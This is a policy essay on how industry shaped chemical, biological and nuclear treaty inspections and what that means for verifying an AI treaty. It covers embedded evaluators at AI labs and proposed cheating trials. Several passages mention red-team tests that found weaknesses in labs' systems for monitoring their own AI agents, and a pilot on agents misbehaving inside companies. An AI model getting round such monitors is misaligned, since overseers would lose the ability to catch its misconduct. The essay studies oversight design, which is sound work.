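The second trial, in March 1990, took place at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore. The team practised everything from the plant's first declaration to a routine inspection. The company stored the drawings that inspectors would need for later visits in a locked container on the site. The team left with some calculations and sketches for its report, but no confidential drawings or operating instructions.

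The third trial, in September 1990, tested a challenge inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana. The organisers asked a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant to join the inspectors and learn as many secrets as he could. He worked out enough about the process from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money.

This was close to a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties, could concentrate on spying for two and a half days and was less closely supervised than the rest of the team. But it showed that the industry's fear was realistic, and it gave negotiators a much better idea of what companies needed to hide at a plant.

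### What the industry asked for and got

The final treaty protects against each problem the companies had raised. It is not always clear that a trial led to a specific clause, since negotiators were already discussing some of these protections when the trials began.

Managed access addresses the problem the Monsanto engineer saw. During a challenge inspection, a plant can cover equipment, put away papers or keep inspectors out of a room, but it must find another way to satisfy them that it is making no weapons. The host government negotiates over how much they see. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the host government agrees to extend it.

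Companies wanted the terms of routine inspections settled before inspectors arrived, because every plant has different secrets. A sample from the middle of a production line, for example, might reveal a valuable catalyst. The OPCW and the host government therefore sign a facility agreement for each Schedule 2 site, with the company closely involved, unless they both decide they don't need one. The agreement lists the areas, records and sampling points open to inspectors. A plant with a secret catalyst could offer samples of the raw material and the finished product instead of the mixture in between. The Baltimore trial also suggested that inspectors could keep such an agreement from creating a hiding place by taking random samples from undeclared tanks connected to the declared equipment.

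Companies also feared what inspectors might do with information after they left. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs, and must classify sensitive data and restrict it to staff who need to see it. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The director-general can waive an inspector's legal immunity for a serious breach, but the Office of Technology Assessment doubted this would deter much, because a government would still have to catch the inspector and be willing to prosecute.

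There was some reason to think such rules could work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had similar rules for nuclear inspectors, and Greco found that allegations of misconduct had been few and not very significant. He also warned that too much secrecy could make a treaty less convincing to the public.

Time limits reduce disruption and the opportunity to spy. At a Schedule 3 plant, an inspector has less than half the time Monsanto's engineer had. At a Schedule 2 plant, the limit is 96 hours, so the company has to rely more on its facility agreement.

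Thresholds and exemptions helped smaller companies, many of which had barely heard of the treaty. In early 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about their duties, and only 110 took part. At that time officials thought at least 10,000 American plants might have to report as producers of other organic chemicals. By 1997 the estimate had fallen to about 1,800, partly because many plants turned out to be below the threshold and partly because industries such as plastics, oil refining and brewing were exempt. Helms distrusted the lower figure because thousands of facilities had not answered the government's survey.

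Most of those 1,800 would fill in a three-page form giving their location and a broad range for their output, without naming any chemicals. Together with about 100 Schedule 3 plants, they would share at most 20 routine inspections a year. If inspectors chose at random, a plant would have about a 1% chance of a visit in any year and a 10% chance over a decade.

### Why companies thought it was worth it

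In 1978 the association had three reasons to support a ban, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. Opposing a ban would look terrible. And if a treaty was coming anyway, they preferred to help write it.

Stigma explains why companies did not fight the treaty openly, but not why they spent years working on sampling and record-keeping, since issuing a statement would have been enough to avoid bad publicity. That work makes more sense as an attempt to prevent a badly designed treaty. There is little sign that the companies feared harsher national rules. They were already subject to strict ones, which made the treaty's demands seem small.

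Even the opponents' figures support that view. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants a year. At $500,000 each, the opponents' highest estimate, they would cost $20 million. Helms cited companies' estimates of paperwork costs, which ran from about $2,000 for a small producer of organic chemicals to $250,000 for a large, diversified company. Using the lower figure for 1,800 plants and the higher one for the 140 or so companies with fuller duties adds $39 million. The total is about 1% of the $4.9 billion that the CMA said environmental rules cost the industry in 1992.

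Some companies also hoped the treaty would eventually make exporting easier. Carpenter had told the Senate that an effective convention could lead to looser export controls on chemicals. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, admitted in 1997 that the association had joined a coalition supporting a bill to reduce those controls, but he denied wanting to lift controls on the ingredients of weapons.

### The disputed $600 million

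The convention also gave companies a reason to fear their own country staying out. It required members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect. The ban was meant to pressure countries that refused to join, but it would also have applied to the United States if the Senate had rejected the treaty.

In 1996 the CMA said American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997 it reduced its upper estimate of lost sales to $227 million. At the April hearing, Webber said the correct figure was $500 million to $600 million in two-way trade, which includes imports. Another White House sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, had presented the $600 million as sales.

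Helms also objected that exports of a single pesticide, Amiton, made up more than half of the new figure and went largely to countries that had not ratified the treaty, so the ban would not affect them. Webber could not answer immediately and promised an analysis, but it was not available when the committee printed the record.

Even $600 million in exports would have been only 1% of the industry's $60 billion total. Webber worried more that trading partners would go beyond the convention's trade ban, and he said Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from April 29. Helms doubted that Europeans would put up barriers against American companies they owned, which made up nearly 30% of the CMA's members. The threat to trade probably made the association campaign harder for ratification, but it can't be why the association had backed a chemical weapons ban since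 1978.

### The hearing of April 15, 1997

Webber called the treaty "the right thing to do". He told the committee that the industry had started with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics, but had helped write the inspection rules, tested them and concluded that they protected business secrets.

Kevin Kearns, whose US Business and Industrial Council represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, argued that large companies supported the treaty because they could afford the lawyers and staff to comply. Smaller ones might spend hundreds of hours finding out whether they used a listed chemical, and could face a $50,000 fine for an honest mistake. Former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told the committee the week before that big companies could cope with bureaucracy and that this kept smaller competitors out.

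Webber replied that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a letter of support from the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which is stronger evidence because the association's 260 members were typically small businesses. The White House also cited the National Federation of Independent Business, but Kearns pointed out that its members were mostly businesses like luncheonettes and insurance agencies, which handle no chemicals.

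Wayne Spears, who owned a company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings, was so protective of his methods that he did not let even his equipment suppliers into his plants. "There is no way I want some guy coming into my plant," he said. He was delaying an expansion that would create at least 200 jobs until he knew how the treaty would affect him. Senator Joseph Biden later said that Spears's company was "not even in the game". The company was not subject to routine inspections, but a challenge inspection could in principle go anywhere.

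Bruce Merrifield, a former assistant secretary of commerce who had started an energy-storage company, warned that the treaty would "open the floodgates of espionage". He said industrial espionage already cost between $25 billion and $100 billion a year, but did not estimate how much inspections would add. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected them to add little, because bribing an employee would be easier for a spy than infiltrating an inspection team.

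Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas manufacturer with about 200 employees, gave the most precise account of what a small company could lose. He supported the treaty's aim and did not mind the form. But an inspector watching one of his reactors could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and Dixie's business depended on keeping those secret. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene had fewer secrets to protect, because anyone could license the process or read about it. This helps explain why many large companies found inspections easier to accept, even if they had no wish to hurt small ones.

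Johnson also noticed that the limit of 20 inspections might not be permanent. Biden at first thought that raising it would need the Senate's approval, then conceded that Johnson might be right. In May he wrote to Johnson that members could in theory raise the limit, but that the US government would strongly oppose it.

Kathleen Bailey, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had the best technical evidence that inspections could expose trade secrets. In government trials, inspectors took soil and water samples from outside the buildings of two chemical plants. At one, the samples revealed what the plant had made at least three weeks earlier. At the other, they also revealed parts of the process, which had commercial value. Reinsch answered that officials would use managed access to keep inspectors away from secrets, but his answer did not address samples taken outdoors. Under the treaty,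 a plant can ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and look only for listed chemicals, but inspectors may send a sample to an outside laboratory if the results on site are inconclusive. Bailey pointed out that an inspector could also secretly carry a sample away.

Sterling Chemicals appeared on both sides. Bailey read out a letter from the company, which had "serious misgivings" about protecting its secrets and expected an inspection to cost at least $200,000. Webber replied that another Sterling executive had just signed the CMA's letter supporting the treaty. The Senate approved the convention nine days later by 74 votes to 26.

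### Conditions for support

A single treaty cannot show which of these conditions were essential. Each one comes with a question that negotiators could ask about another industry.

1. The leading companies earn nothing from what the treaty bans. How much revenue would they lose if everyone complied? For American chemical companies in 1978, the answer was almost none.
2. The banned activity carries a stigma. Would companies be embarrassed to defend it in public?
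3. Inspectors can confirm compliance without learning the most valuable secrets. What can an expert steal during a trial inspection, and how much of it can the plant hide without also hiding a violation?
4. Companies can influence the procedures before governments settle them. Do negotiators test the draft at working sites, and are they willing to change it afterwards?
5. Compliance costs little compared with existing regulation. Is that also true for small companies, and for those whose whole business depends on one secret process?
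6. Foreign competitors face the same inspections. What share of the world's production is in countries likely to join?
7. Staying outside the treaty is expensive. How much trade would a company lose if its own government refused to ratify, and do the figures survive questions from an opponent?
8. One organisation can negotiate for most of the industry. The CMA's members owned over 90% of American capacity, but the treaty also covered many companies that did not belong to it. Who speaks for the companies outside the main association?

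## What did industry's role do to verification in practice?

American chemical companies had helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules. But after the treaty took effect in April 1997, the US government did most of the early damage to inspections by writing exemptions into US law and declaring the country's chemical plants almost three years late. The industry's resistance came later and was milder.

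### The American exemptions

Inspectors who enter a country work under its national law. The U.S. Congress, in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, narrowed their powers in three main ways:

- The president may refuse an inspection of any American site if it might threaten national security. The treaty obliges members to accept challenge inspections anywhere on their territory.
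- No sample that inspectors collect may leave the United States for analysis, although the treaty lets them use certified laboratories abroad.
- A plant need not report a mixture, or admit routine inspectors to check it, if the mixture contains less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed on 30% with other governments, according to Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*.

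The chemical industry did not ask for these terms, according to Smithson, an arms control analyst who followed the treaty closely. The Senate first imposed the ban on exporting samples as a condition of approving the treaty, and many of its conditions began as demands from Senator Jesse Helms. According to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspection rules, and the objections came from members of Congress.

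Congress was still responding partly to a business concern. The Congressional Research Service (2002) lists protecting companies' confidential information as one purpose of the exemptions, alongside national security. At the 1997 Senate hearing, opponents had warned that samples could reveal how a plant made its products. The 80% rule also spared some companies paperwork. Smithson's account describes the industry as a whole, so it doesn't rule out that one of those companies asked for the rule.

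Two other governments told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. By 2008 national thresholds for mixtures ranged from 0% to 80%. The American rule on mixtures had spared some plants from filing a form, but in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the industry's world association, ICCA, complained that the differences between countries made trade and manufacturing harder for international companies.

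Some of the Act's other terms protect companies without helping to hide violations. It keeps employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies off inspection visits, so a company has less reason to fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution case. A company that loses a secret can sue the US government, which must disprove the claim once the company has made a plausible case. The president must report every year on who claims to have lost trade secrets to inspectors.

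The Act also lets an owner refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must issue one promptly if the paperwork is in order, but a challenge inspection requires probable cause, as a criminal search does. An owner who willfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day, and up to a year in prison if convicted of doing so knowingly. An AI treaty would need a much larger fine, because at the rental price assumed earlier, a cloud provider with 10,000 chips could collect $25,000 in rent in about 50 minutes.

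### Almost three years late

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave each member 30 days after the treaty took effect to declare its relevant chemical plants. The US Congress did not pass the law needed to carry out the treaty until October 1998. President Clinton divided the work among agencies in June 1999, and draft regulations followed in July. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration issued an interim rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), on December 30. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, the first company declarations were due on March 30, 2000. That was about 34 months after the treaty's deadline.

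Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, blames a "bureaucratic logjam, rather than industry resistance". The dates support that reading, since companies could not comment on draft regulations before July 1999 and the interim rule came out five months later. Their comments can therefore explain at most five of the 34 months.

The index of those comments, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, lists 18 submissions totalling 213 pages. Dow wrote 93 of those pages and the Chemical Manufacturers Association 37, together about three-fifths of the total. Page counts do not show what the two organisations wanted or whether they got it. *Interim Final Rule* reports that only four companies and associations commented on the interim rule, which suggests that most of the others were satisfied or had given up.

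The United States' delay in declaring its plants shifted the burden of inspection to other countries. According to Levy, European governments protested that their countries had received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998. Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections at home until the United States declared its plants, according to Smithson. The OPCW could have carried out two or three industry inspections a week in the second half of 1999, but its director-general expected only a "token rate". American companies had wanted foreign competitors to face the same inspections as they did, but for three years their own government gave those competitors reason to complain that American plants were not being inspected.

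### Inspections and leaks

The OPCW had completed more than 85 inspections by the end of October 1997 and more than 500 by mid-June 1999, about 120 of them at commercial plants. From 2014 until the pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year. Member governments set that number when they agree the OPCW's budget, though companies can lobby them to keep it low.

The worst early friction in the United States was at military sites and did not involve chemical companies. American escorts once refused to let inspectors borrow or buy a plug adapter because it was not approved equipment. They also limited how many munitions inspectors could tag for sampling. Smithson reports that the United States consistently received the lowest of the OPCW's three grades for cooperation, and that Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments against tagging and sampling almost word for word.

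Chemical companies had feared losing secrets, but there is little evidence that they did. In 2008 ICCA, an association of chemical companies, reported no major problems with the OPCW's protection of business information. This is fairly good evidence, because ICCA had good reason to publicise a leak. However, a company may never learn that a competitor has copied its process.

The best-known breach since then involved an inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In February 2020 an OPCW investigation concluded that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations over the inquiry. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers, accusing them of trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. An AI inspectorate that kept model weights or training code at its headquarters would be a far more tempting target for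 spies.

### What the industry resisted

ICCA has opposed making routine inspections tougher. It wrote in 2008 that the industry had always understood them as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. In its view, a country that suspected another should ask for a challenge inspection. ICCA also wanted the OPCW to prioritize destroying existing weapons, and saw no urgency in settling the technical problems of sampling.

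No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use such procedures when a great power backs the suspect. ICCA's position therefore relies on a procedure that has never been used to detect cheating. Governments are to blame for not using it, but the industry's preference would leave inspectors with few other ways to detect cheating.

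ICCA supported some expansions of inspection. It wanted inspections to cover more countries and more producers of ordinary organic chemicals, and it wanted inspectors to choose sites by risk. Most of its members were in countries that already received inspections, so wider coverage would also have spread the burden of inspection.

In a late 2016 speech, *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Cal Dooley, who led the American Chemistry Council, objected to the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security. He argued that the treaty limited what the organisation could do to help countries build skills in these areas, and that other bodies already dealt with safety. He also condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria and offered the OPCW technical help. Dooley was resisting a wider mandate, but this does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since preventing industrial accidents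 was never the treaty's main purpose.

### Drug companies and the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. Talks on a protocol that would add them began in Geneva in January 1995. The talks collapsed in August 2001, a few weeks after the United States rejected the draft (Acronym Institute, 2001).

Drug companies' first experience with inspections was bad. In the early 1990s, under an arrangement with Britain and Russia, the US government gave Russian officials wide access to two American commercial plants despite the companies' concerns. Levy writes that no secrets appear to have leaked, but that companies concluded they could not count on their own government to protect them. Trial inspections, by contrast, had helped the chemical industry build a good working relationship with officials.

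They also had more to lose, because a living production strain can reproduce. A chemical sample can reveal part of a process, but a thief who takes a sample of the strain may be able to make the product. Someone who steals model weights may likewise be able to reproduce the model's capabilities. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) add in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* that such companies spend heavily on research and can recover the money only if they keep the results secret.

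The companies mainly opposed "clarification visits", in which inspectors would resolve doubts about a plant's declaration without accusing anyone. When negotiators circulated a proposal for these visits, industry leaders sent a protest letter to the national security adviser, the commerce secretary and a senior arms control official, according to Seachrist. The industry did not oppose all visits. A joint paper by the Federation of American Scientists and the drug companies' association, available from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), describes visits in which a country could protect confidential information but had to make every reasonable effort to answer inspectors' questions another way.

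The US government had its own reasons to reject the protocol. Levy describes Commerce and Defense department officials who doubted that inspections could find a hidden weapons programme and feared that they might wrongly implicate legitimate businesses. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the draft would not improve verification and would put national security and business secrets at risk. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed secret American biodefense projects that declarations or visits might have exposed, including one that had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

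Dando and Whitby (2025) recount that Mahley later called the chemical treaty an "albatross" for the biological talks because so many people treated it as a model. His complaint has some merit, because inspectors can weigh a declared stock of chemicals and check whether any is missing, but a vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days.

Reports from the time disagree about how much industry influenced the American withdrawal. BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) attributes it to companies' fear of industrial espionage. Three weeks later, BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) put the danger to biological defenses first. The Arms Control Association argued before the rejection that the draft protocol was already generous to the United States on every point Washington considered critical. If that was right, more protection for companies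 would probably not have saved the protocol.

Companies probably did more to weaken the draft protocol than to defeat it. Each protection for their secrets made visits less likely to catch cheating, which let officials who already disliked the protocol reject it as ineffective. The U.S. government also chose not to do what had worked with the chemical industry. By late 1999, other countries had held trial visits, including one at a Swiss vaccine plant, while Congress was still considering whether to require any in the United States. CSIS later brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

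### Strategic points and Iraq

Civil nuclear companies won a limit on inspections, and the treaty still worked. Around 1970, countries that had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to agree with the IAEA on inspections. Companies in West Germany, Japan and elsewhere feared that inspectors would pass on the designs of their enrichment and fuel plants. Their competitors in the nuclear-armed states faced no compulsory inspections, although the United States and Britain had offered in 1967 to open their civil plants to inspection.

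The Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, a state-funded West German laboratory, developed a less revealing method. Inspectors would follow nuclear material through a plant by measuring it at a few agreed places and would not need to see the machinery in between. The treaty's preamble endorses checks at "certain strategic points", and the IAEA's model agreement of 1971 limits routine inspections to those points and the plant's records. The West German government wanted this as much as the companies did, so it is hard to say how much the industry achieved alone.

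The method compares an operator's records with what inspectors find. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find only 118 kg, the operator must explain the missing 2 kg, which could be measurement error or theft. The inspectors can do this check without learning how the plant works. Scher and Thiergart's accounting for chip-hours applies the same idea to data centers.

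Checking records against inventory can verify only the material that someone has recorded. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear fuel and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb with material and equipment it had never declared. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research complex the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings its inspectors had no routine right to enter.

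The strategic-points rule was only partly to blame. Inspectors with full access to every declared building might have found the work at Tuwaitha, but not the enrichment plant Iraq was building at Tarmiya, because nobody had told them to go there. The IAEA could already request special inspections but had not used this power to look for undeclared sites. Governments with spy satellites had not given it the evidence to do so.

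The limit on access protected companies' secrets reasonably well at honest plants, but it failed when governments treated a clean result at those plants as proof about a whole country. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for additional agreements that let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. The model also allows managed access, so the agency could search more widely while still protecting commercial secrets.

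### How AI compares

| | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear, around 1970 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of secrets | High for specialised makers, low for bulk producers | Very high, and a thief can grow a stolen strain | High for enrichment and fuel plants | Very high, and a thief can copy weights exactly |
| Is the banned activity the main product? | No | No | No, though some plants could make bomb material | Yes, if the treaty caps frontier training |
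| Number of firms | About 2,000 US plants | Many drug and biotech firms | Few, often with state backing | A few labs, chip designers and large clouds |
| Benefit of joining | Continued trade in listed chemicals | Little for companies | Easier access to foreign fuel and technology | Restraint by rivals, perhaps access to chips |
| Outcome | Inspections, with national exemptions | No inspections | Inspections of declared material, broader after Iraq | No treaty |

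The second row is the biggest reason to doubt that AI companies will behave as chemical companies did. To comply, American chemical companies had to fill out forms, commit staff time and accept some risk to their secrets, but they lost almost no business. A cap on frontier training would stop a lab from making its next product, and chipmakers and cloud providers would lose some of their best customers.

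Drug companies did not sell what their treaty banned, yet they still fought the inspections. An industry with no banned product to defend may therefore still withhold its support. Like a drug company, a frontier lab has valuable information that a thief could copy, and it also has to worry about lost sales. But a lab that fears a dangerous race with its competitors could gain something from inspections that drug and chemical companies could not, because they did not need a treaty to escape such a race.

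The chemical treaty is a better comparison for an AI treaty that restricts labs less. Under Daley's proposal, in which labs declare large training runs and let monitors watch them, a lab could keep selling everything it sells now. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be closer still to the chemical treaty, because no leading lab depends on revenue from that use.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out two other differences. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the industry could hire away almost anyone able to inspect it. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely apply. But as early as 2008, ICCA complained that the treaty's definition of a plant site, which dated from the 1980s, no longer matched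 how companies worked.

That complaint has a close parallel in cloud computing. Many chemical companies now share industrial parks, whose managers supply services but may have no right to let inspectors into tenants' buildings. In some parks, each tenant files its own declaration, which can leave shared facilities such as waste treatment out of all of them. In others, tenants sign contracts that let the manager file for everyone and give inspectors access. A cloud provider hosting several labs would have the same choice. If each lab filed its own declaration, the network connecting their chips might go undeclared.

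The American exemptions apply most directly to AI, since any AI treaty would also depend on national laws. A legislature could let its president refuse inspections of a data center, or forbid inspectors to take a chip's activity log abroad, even if no company had asked for either. Other countries would probably copy these exemptions, as they planned to do with the one on chemical samples. American labs would then depend on inspections of their Chinese competitors that China could refuse just as easily.

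Trust between companies and their own government also matters, as it did for the drug companies. After its dispute with the Pentagon and the June order that took its models offline, Anthropic would have some reason to doubt that the government would protect its secrets during foreign inspections.

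## How can negotiators use industry expertise without ceding control?

Negotiators will have to learn how chips and data centers work from companies that would lose money under strict inspections. Excluding those companies would be a mistake, since the chemical industry's advice made the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections more workable. But companies can explain, propose and build things without making any of the decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, industry engineers sat on technical panels and reported which substitutes were ready, but only governments could change the limits.

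### Specifications and hostile tests

If a treaty names a product, the product's maker gains a guaranteed market and can use a software update to change how inspections work. Negotiators could instead publish what a device must measure and how accurately, and make the device compulsory only after two suppliers have independently built one. Similarly, the Internet Engineering Task Force gives a specification its highest status only when at least two independent implementations work together. This approach takes longer, and governments may have to pay for a second supplier if the market is too small to attract one.

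Publishing a specification also lets people look for weaknesses in it. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that features on today's chips could support a basic verification scheme, but that anyone willing to tamper with the chips could easily break it. Each government should therefore let the other's experts try to defeat the verification equipment before either government relies on it.

The US government chose its current encryption standard, AES, in much this way. Its standards agency began the process in 1997, let rival teams attack 15 published designs from 1998, and picked one by two Belgians in 2000. AES has held up well since, but negotiators of an AI treaty may not have as long to choose. Governments may also keep their best attacks secret to use later.

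Smaller tests can be quick. METR's *Updates* lists two from 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both tests uncovered new weaknesses. A lab has good reason to want its monitoring systems to work, so equipment it built only to satisfy inspectors would probably have more weaknesses.

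### Pay and careers

Inspectors are more independent if companies pay into a common fund and the treaty body decides who inspects whom. There is good evidence for this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other staff rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the fund may not explain all of the improvement.

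Under a common fund, companies can no longer pick an inspector who already knows their systems. The fund can also create a new dependence if one company pays a third of the budget and threatens to stop, so governments should collect the money in advance.

Limits on changing jobs are meant to keep inspectors from going easy on a future employer. Suppose 40 inspectors leave each year, and the treaty bars them from working for an inspected company for 12 months. Paying each of them the difference between a $130,000 inspector's salary and a $500,000 lab salary would cost $14.8 million a year. That is affordable, but the ban might still put off good applicants.

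The evidence that banning inspectors from later joining industry helps is mixed. A 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill, though some who joined firms defending clients against the commission had not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally limits staff to seven years, which keeps inspectors from becoming entrenched but also forces out experienced ones. A short ban on joining companies they have personally inspected seems better than a long ban on joining the whole industry.

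### Review dates and a public record

A company that likes a threshold can protect it by making sure nobody revisits it. The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years, and governments tightened the limits several times. Four years would be too long for AI, because at the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a fixed cap would become 16 times as permissive in that time.

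Annual reviews would suit AI better, though each one would bring another round of lobbying and make data centers harder to plan. The treaty should also specify what happens if governments can't agree. If the cap then fell automatically, companies that wanted a looser one would gain nothing by stalling and would have to argue for it publicly.

Negotiators should also publish every text a company gives them, with its author and date. Companies could black out secrets and unfixed security flaws, but not the wording they want in the treaty. Publication would let outsiders challenge that wording. Within days of the leak of Anthropic's draft bill, critics had found its weak clauses and the company had promised to rewrite some of them. One leak is limited evidence, and a public register of these texts would push some lobbying into phone calls, but it would cost little to run.

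### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest thing to resident inspectors that any frontier lab has described in detail. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Their access is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The table compares their position with that of a US bank supervisor.

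| | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | A government agency |
| Who pays? | METR raises its own money | The agency, partly from fees on banks |
| What may they publish? | Their findings, minus what Anthropic redacts | Very little, since findings are usually confidential |
| Who can remove them? | Anthropic, by ending access | The agency |

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it has other funding. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, is in a weaker position. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest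 user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, its host. In May, before its staff moved in, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The terms on publication have since improved. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review but has no such veto over the embedded team's findings. It can still require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

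The companies' power to withhold information matters more for some subjects than for others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot that examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. But when METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the company removed most of the best evidence. A treaty that limited training would need that kind of evidence, so the pilot is a poor guide to how much companies would disclose to treaty inspectors.

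Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Treaty inspectors could allow similar scrutiny by showing the full evidence to experts from each government, even if the public saw only a summary.

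Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic published its terms a month later. Its promise not to veto findings answers part of the criticism, but nothing in the terms appears to stop it from ending the arrangement. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

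Evaluators also give thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses.

### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. These supervisors have much stronger legal powers than METR, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. If they were still lenient with banks, a treaty's evaluators would need more than legal independence.

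In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them New York Fed employees. Many described a culture where staff feared contradicting their bosses and softened their findings until everyone could agree. Some thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, partly because they relied on those banks for information. One reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

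Carmen Segarra's recordings suggest that the problem continued after the report. The New York Fed placed Segarra inside Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her the next year. In the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, her colleagues worry about a deal that one of them calls "legal but shady", yet they are reluctant to press the bank about it. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

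Interviews and one employee's tapes cannot show how often supervisors went easy on banks, and there is evidence that close supervision can work even if some supervisors are too deferential. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The banks that received more attention took fewer risks and grew just as fast.

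The banking evidence supports resident inspectors, but not on Anthropic's terms. It also shows that independent pay won't be enough if inspectors' own managers discourage bad news. An AI inspectorate could rotate its resident inspectors every year or two, send a second team unannounced to repeat some of their checks, and let any inspector attach a dissent to a report. METR already has one advantage over bank supervisors in that it can tell the public when a company has held something back.

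### Two labs checking each other

Fist suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic try verifying each other. They would set up a data center, train some models there, and find out what each could prove to the other with existing technology. Governments could then build on what the companies had tested.

A useful trial would include deliberate cheating. The labs could agree on a mock limit for a small cluster, and a referee would secretly tell the host to break it on certain days. The visiting team would have to say which days those were. The trial should measure four things:

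- how many of the violations the visitors catch
- how often they raise a false alarm
- how many chip-hours the host loses
- what a separate team, told to steal secrets as the Monsanto engineer was in 1990, manages to learn

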